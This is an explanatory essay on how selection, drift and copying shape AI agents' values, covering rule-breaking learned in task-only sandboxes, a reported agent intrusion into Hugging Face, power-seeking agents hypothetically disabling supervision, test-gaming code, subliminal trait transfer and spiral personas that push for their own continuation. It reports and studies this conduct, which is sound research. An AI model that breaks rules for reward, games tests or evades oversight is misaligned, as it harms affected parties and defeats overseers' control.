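The result depends on all copies facing the same draw. If each copy faced a separate draw, a lineage that always did the task would grow fastest. If the draw is common to all copies half the time, the best share doing the task is 88%. Real selection is a mixture of this kind. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update affected every copy at once, whereas one dissatisfied customer affects only one. The result also depends on the rewards being all-or-nothing. If copies that refuse a rewarded task still leave some successors, the best policy may be to obey the rule every time, even though people occasionally reward breaking it.

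This forecast could turn out to be wrong, unlike the claim that the fittest will persist. If the assumptions hold, the most successful lineages should do the task about 80% of the time where people reward it 80% of the time, and never do it where people never reward it.

### How task-only training undoes good conduct

An agent doesn't know the odds in advance, so Brennan and colleagues also model one that learns them by counting which choice the environment rewarded in each situation. They call this socialization when people give the rewards. They then move the agent to a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. After H lessons in which people rewarded good conduct and n sandbox exposures, the chance that a copy breaks the rule is (1 + n)/(2 + H + n), assuming the agent started with no leaning either way.

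After 100 lessons in good conduct this chance is about 1%, and raising it to 50% takes 100 sandbox exposures. Learned conduct is fairly durable in this sense, but if an evaluator checks one copy at each exposure, a violation is more likely than not within 12 exposures. That number is 4 after 10 lessons and only 37 after 1,000. An agent that forgets is far more vulnerable. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven exposures are enough to reverse any amount of earlier teaching.

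Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks. They trained the networks to predict which choice the environment would reward, with about 139 lessons in each situation, and then put them in the sandbox. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 exposures per situation. Networks that trained only on their latest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures.

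The paper opens with an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were judged only on whether they captured a "flag" from a target program. If agents were copied on this basis alone, selection would favour those that complete the task even when that means breaking a rule. But Brennan and colleagues stress that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

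They also acknowledge that the model leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators, and options such as asking a person for advice. It assumes that the environment rewards what people really want, which the GPT-4o episode shows isn't always true. It is still unclear whether language models match the odds or keep their conduct in the way the theory predicts. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on an open-weight language model. People would first reward good conduct, and a sandbox would then reward only the task, or the other way round.

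### Same behaviour, different motives

Even a successful forecast of an AI's behaviour would not establish which values produced it. The behavioural selection model, an account of how training shapes an AI's motives, makes this problem explicit. In this model, patterns of computation compete inside a single AI. A pattern's fitness is its influence on what the AI does after release, and it gains influence by causing behaviour that training rewards.

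Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for passing tests and for pleasing an automated judge. An agent that cares only about reward will do both, and so will an agent that wants power in the long run, if it realises that it must perform well to be released. An agent with only a patchwork of narrow habits, such as writing whatever makes a test pass, could do equally well without any overall goal. Training can't favour one over the others based on behaviour, because they all behave the same way. After release they may differ greatly. The power-seeking agent might try to disable its supervision when it sees a chance, while the agent with narrow habits might carry on writing code.

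The motive the company intended may be less fit than any of them. If a test contains a mistake, an agent that tries to do what its developers meant will fail it, while an agent that writes code to match the mistake will pass.

Something other than selection must then help determine which motives an AI ends up with. The AI may keep dispositions from the human text it first learned from, or training may favour motives that are simpler to represent. Some researchers argue that power-seeking is likely because many long-term goals would lead to it. Others object that counting possible goals gives little evidence of which ones a neural network will learn.

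New situations can distinguish some of the motives. Developers could offer an agent a high reward for doing something openly harmful. An agent that cares only about reward would accept and reveal its motive, but one that wants to be released would refuse, so this test could remove the first kind and leave the second. Brennan and colleagues suggest keeping a rule fixed while making the task increasingly valuable. An agent that weighs the rule against the task's value will break the rule more often as that value rises, while one that has learned to treat all such cases alike will not.

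The behavioural selection model has limits. Training can't reward a way of cheating that an AI never tries, so accidents early in training may have lasting effects. Developers also shape motives more directly, for instance by training an AI on written descriptions of how it should behave. The selection model's main limit is that it largely leaves out what happens when AIs reflect on their own aims or pick up ideas from one another through a shared memory. Their motives could then change after release without further training.

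## Do AI values change as models and personas are copied?

The values that AI systems express can change from one version or copy to the next, even without selection. Gradual change in these values is called value drift, and it has at least three possible causes: selection, random drift and biased copying. In random drift, a new model learns from a sample of an older model's output that happens to contain too much or too little of some trait. In biased copying, every copy is pushed in the same direction, as when chatbots tone down rude text each time they rewrite it.

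Exact copies of a model's weights don't drift. A lineage changes only if some step loses or alters information. Fine-tuning, retelling and retraining on a model's output can all do this.

### Losing a trait by chance

Gilestro models the simplest case of one model learning from another's output. A parent model has a probability of producing each of many items, which may be facts, skills or ways of behaving. A child model is trained on a random sample of the parent's output, and its own probabilities become the frequencies in that sample. Gilestro shows that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use to work out how chance alone changes the frequency of a gene.

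Suppose a model admits uncertainty in 1% of its outputs, and a developer trains its successor on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 admits uncertainty is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. There is another 37% chance that exactly one does, which keeps the frequency at 1%, and a 26% chance that two or more do, which makes the disposition more common. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the general formula for the chance that a trait with frequency p is missing from a sample of M, which is (1 − p)^M.

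Averaged over many lineages, the frequency is still 1%, so there is no systematic pressure against the disposition. But a lineage that reaches zero stays there, because this simple learner never produces anything it hasn't seen. If the retraining goes on long enough, each lineage will show the disposition either never or always. Since the average can't change, about 99 lineages in 100 will lose it and about one will show it in every output.

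Larger samples make the disposition much less likely to be lost. With 1,000 outputs instead of 100, the chance of losing it in one generation is about one in 23,000. Real training sets are far larger, so random drift mainly threatens dispositions that a model shows very rarely, such as how it responds to an unusual emergency.

Fresh real data can bring a lost item back, much as immigrants bring new genes into an isolated village. In Gilestro's model, the effect depends on the number of real examples and hardly at all on their share of the training set. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the variety in the source, and ten preserve 95%, however much model output surrounds them. Bringing back a particular rare item takes more examples. If 1% of real examples show it, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including it. The examples must also cover the right subject. When Gilestro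 devoted a fixed amount of real data to one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount was spread over all ten. This effect is not always desirable for values, since human text could also bring back a disposition that the developer had deliberately removed.

Trained networks don't copy as neutrally as the simple learner. Gilestro's sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they could produce a lost item again. An image generator had the opposite bias. After fifteen generations of training on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it had reduced thirty kinds of digit to one, although adding about 10% real digits kept all thirty. These experiments didn't test values, so the case for values still rests on analogy.

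### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a more surprising way for a trait to pass between models, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls, then used the numbers to fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same original model. The student came to prefer owls too.

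The effect can be large but is easily disrupted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, using 10,000 number sequences each time. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a model that preferred wolves, it did so in up to 50.4%. Without the standard opening instruction it had seen in training, the same trained model mentioned wolves in only 12.9%. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

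Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the model's weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a much smaller model when all its weights were trained, so full fine-tuning isn't a reliable safeguard.

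Blank and colleagues' explanation is that an instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires much the same shift. This makes the student love cats too if it is built from the same model, but it may have no such effect in a different model, because different models represent ideas differently. When the researchers undid the shift in trained students, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

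This would explain why the original experiments worked mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Tang and colleagues tested how strict this condition is. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference among successes (percentage points) |
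|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is usually slight. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. If this holds for values more important than a favourite animal, hidden traits should spread mostly within model families, such as a developer's successive models or fine-tunes of one open model. Copying errors may also be systematic, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express traits related to the teacher's.

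*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hidden trait survives repeated copying through chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. The owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untreated base model never did in 300 attempts. The rate fell in all three chains, which ended between 18% and 25%. Chance alone would probably have scattered them more widely, so this looks like a copying bias that pulls students back towards the base model. The exact rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains based on how much of their teachers' output passed the filter.

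The decline is reassuring, and Vo and colleagues note that Roe and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they repeatedly retrained models on text that openly showed a trait. Seven traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the few runs where one grew, the model's writing got worse. But without the standard opening instruction, the tenth students never mentioned owls, even though their internal activity was still shifted in the owl-lovers' direction on all 20 test questions. A behavioural test without that instruction would have missed the trait.

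### Fifty retellings

Models can also pass on text without retraining, by rewriting what another model wrote. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 retellings. They used six models, all now old, and asked them to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each text had only one successor, so selection couldn't act on the chains.

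The texts changed anyway. Toxicity, which here means rude or disrespectful language as scored by a classifier, soon fell almost to zero however toxic the first text was. Perez and colleagues call such an end point an attractor, and they estimate it by fitting a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is close to 0, the starting text has little effect on the result. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s). With invented values of I = 0.02 and s = 0.2, a very toxic text that scores 0.9 would score 0.2 after one chain and 0.06 after a second, and would approach 0.025 with further chains.

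Texts changed more when the instructions were looser. "Continue" changed them more than "take inspiration", which changed them more than "rephrase". Results from a single retelling also didn't reliably predict later ones. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine retellings Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who tested only one retelling could therefore choose the model whose texts end up more toxic.

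People don't republish everything, so selection can act on top of the bias. Riis simulated this with a simple text generator trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then retrained repeatedly on its own output. Without filtering, the generator gradually lost rare word combinations. Keeping only passages that it could easily continue slowed the loss but made the text more repetitive.

### Changes between releases

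Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of values across real releases in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each question had 625 versions with different invented circumstances, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as achievement, tradition and benevolence, and compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people.

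Zhang and colleagues report that the answers of GPT, Qwen and Llama models shifted from one generation to the next and became more concentrated. The shift is clearer than the concentration. On their scale, GPT-3.5-turbo's average profile was 1.079 from the human average and GPT-5's was 0.974, while the average distance between people was 0.527. But in their figures for individual models, GPT-5 had a wider spread (0.150) than GPT-4o (0.116) or GPT-3.5-turbo (0.099), so answers did not become steadily more concentrated. The answers are also to a questionnaire designed for people and may not predict what a model does.

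Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to training data and alignment, the training that developers use to make models behave as they want. This explanation is sensible and doesn't require selection, since a company can train the same trait into every new model. Rival companies' models could grow alike because they learn from similar text. Evidence of selection would have to include rejected models, such as candidates that a company tested but never released. If these consistently had different values from the chosen models, and the next generation inherited the chosen models' values, selection would be a plausible cause.

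### Spiral personas

Selection may be easier to observe in personas, because users copy them freely and in public. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes the best-known case. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and some other websites for people whose chatbots had seemingly "awakened". Many of these personas dwelt on spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, so Lopez called them spiral personas. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a surge that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

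Users carried the personas between chats in two main ways. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this kind in a new conversation. A "spore" is a longer record of one particular persona, which lets a user restore it later or move it to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Users shared both on forums they set up for the purpose. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT with GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a similar persona.

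Some users also posted long manifestos in the hope that future models would train on them. This hope has some basis, since Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes. But researchers in such experiments design the documents to plant one behaviour, whereas the manifestos vary, and developers can filter them out.

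The copying was not always accurate. Lopez gave five models a message that one persona had written entirely in emoji and other symbols. Several found loosely similar themes of cycles, awareness and community. One read the message as advice on protecting human imagination, and another said it had no meaning.

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* explores what follows if these personas really are like parasites. Douglas argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spreads by harming users, and we could infer little about the danger from its good intentions.

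In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that depends on its host for a long time spreads less if the host collapses. By analogy, Douglas expects personas that people keep for private conversation to become fairly harmless, and those that drive people to post constantly to be more harmful. Patterns that spread through training data could be more harmful still, since they depend on a person only until the text is uploaded. Once AIs pass a pattern directly to one another, its spread no longer depends on people, so selection no longer protects them at all.

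Douglas draws four predictions from this:

- By late 2026, distinct strains should exist for different routes and audiences. If the personas still look alike, or the same ones use several routes, that counts against the theory.
- Features that help a pattern spread, such as a wish to continue existing or calls for AI rights, should last longer than decoration such as spirals.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
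- Cases should divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between. Douglas is least sure of this.

The deadline for distinct strains to appear has now arrived, but Lopez's survey is a weak baseline for checking whether they have. Lopez didn't draw a random sample or count how many copies each seed produced. People who quietly enjoyed a persona, or quickly lost interest, had no reason to post, so a search of public posts will make the personas look better at recruiting evangelists than they are. GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT further complicates the check, since spirals might fade simply because the model that produced them most readily is gone.

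Users' motives may also explain much of the copying. Users have good reason to save a persona they are fond of, and to tell others about one they believe is conscious. Lopez found that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among these users, and that personas hostile to the spiral ideas seemed to mirror their users' views. Users also deliberately tested and improved the seeds, which is closer to breeding than to infection. One reader of Douglas's post suggested that training a model for engagement would be enough to produce vaguely spiritual talk, since such text is common online and some people find it very engaging. That could account for the April surge without any self-spreading pattern, but not for the seeds and spores that followed.

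In 2005 Bruce Edmonds, who builds computer models of societies, concluded in the *Journal of Memetics* that the study of memes had failed, because the analogy with genes had explained and predicted nothing that people couldn't explain without it. Critics have often added that nobody settled what counts as one meme. Douglas's "pattern" has the same problem, since it could be the wording of a seed, the spiral imagery or the wish to continue existing, and each would give a different count of copies. Seeds are pieces of text, so a researcher could search for copies and see which versions multiply. But users rewrite seeds freely, and if the pattern survives rewriting, as Douglas's theory implies, a search for matching words would miss many of its copies.
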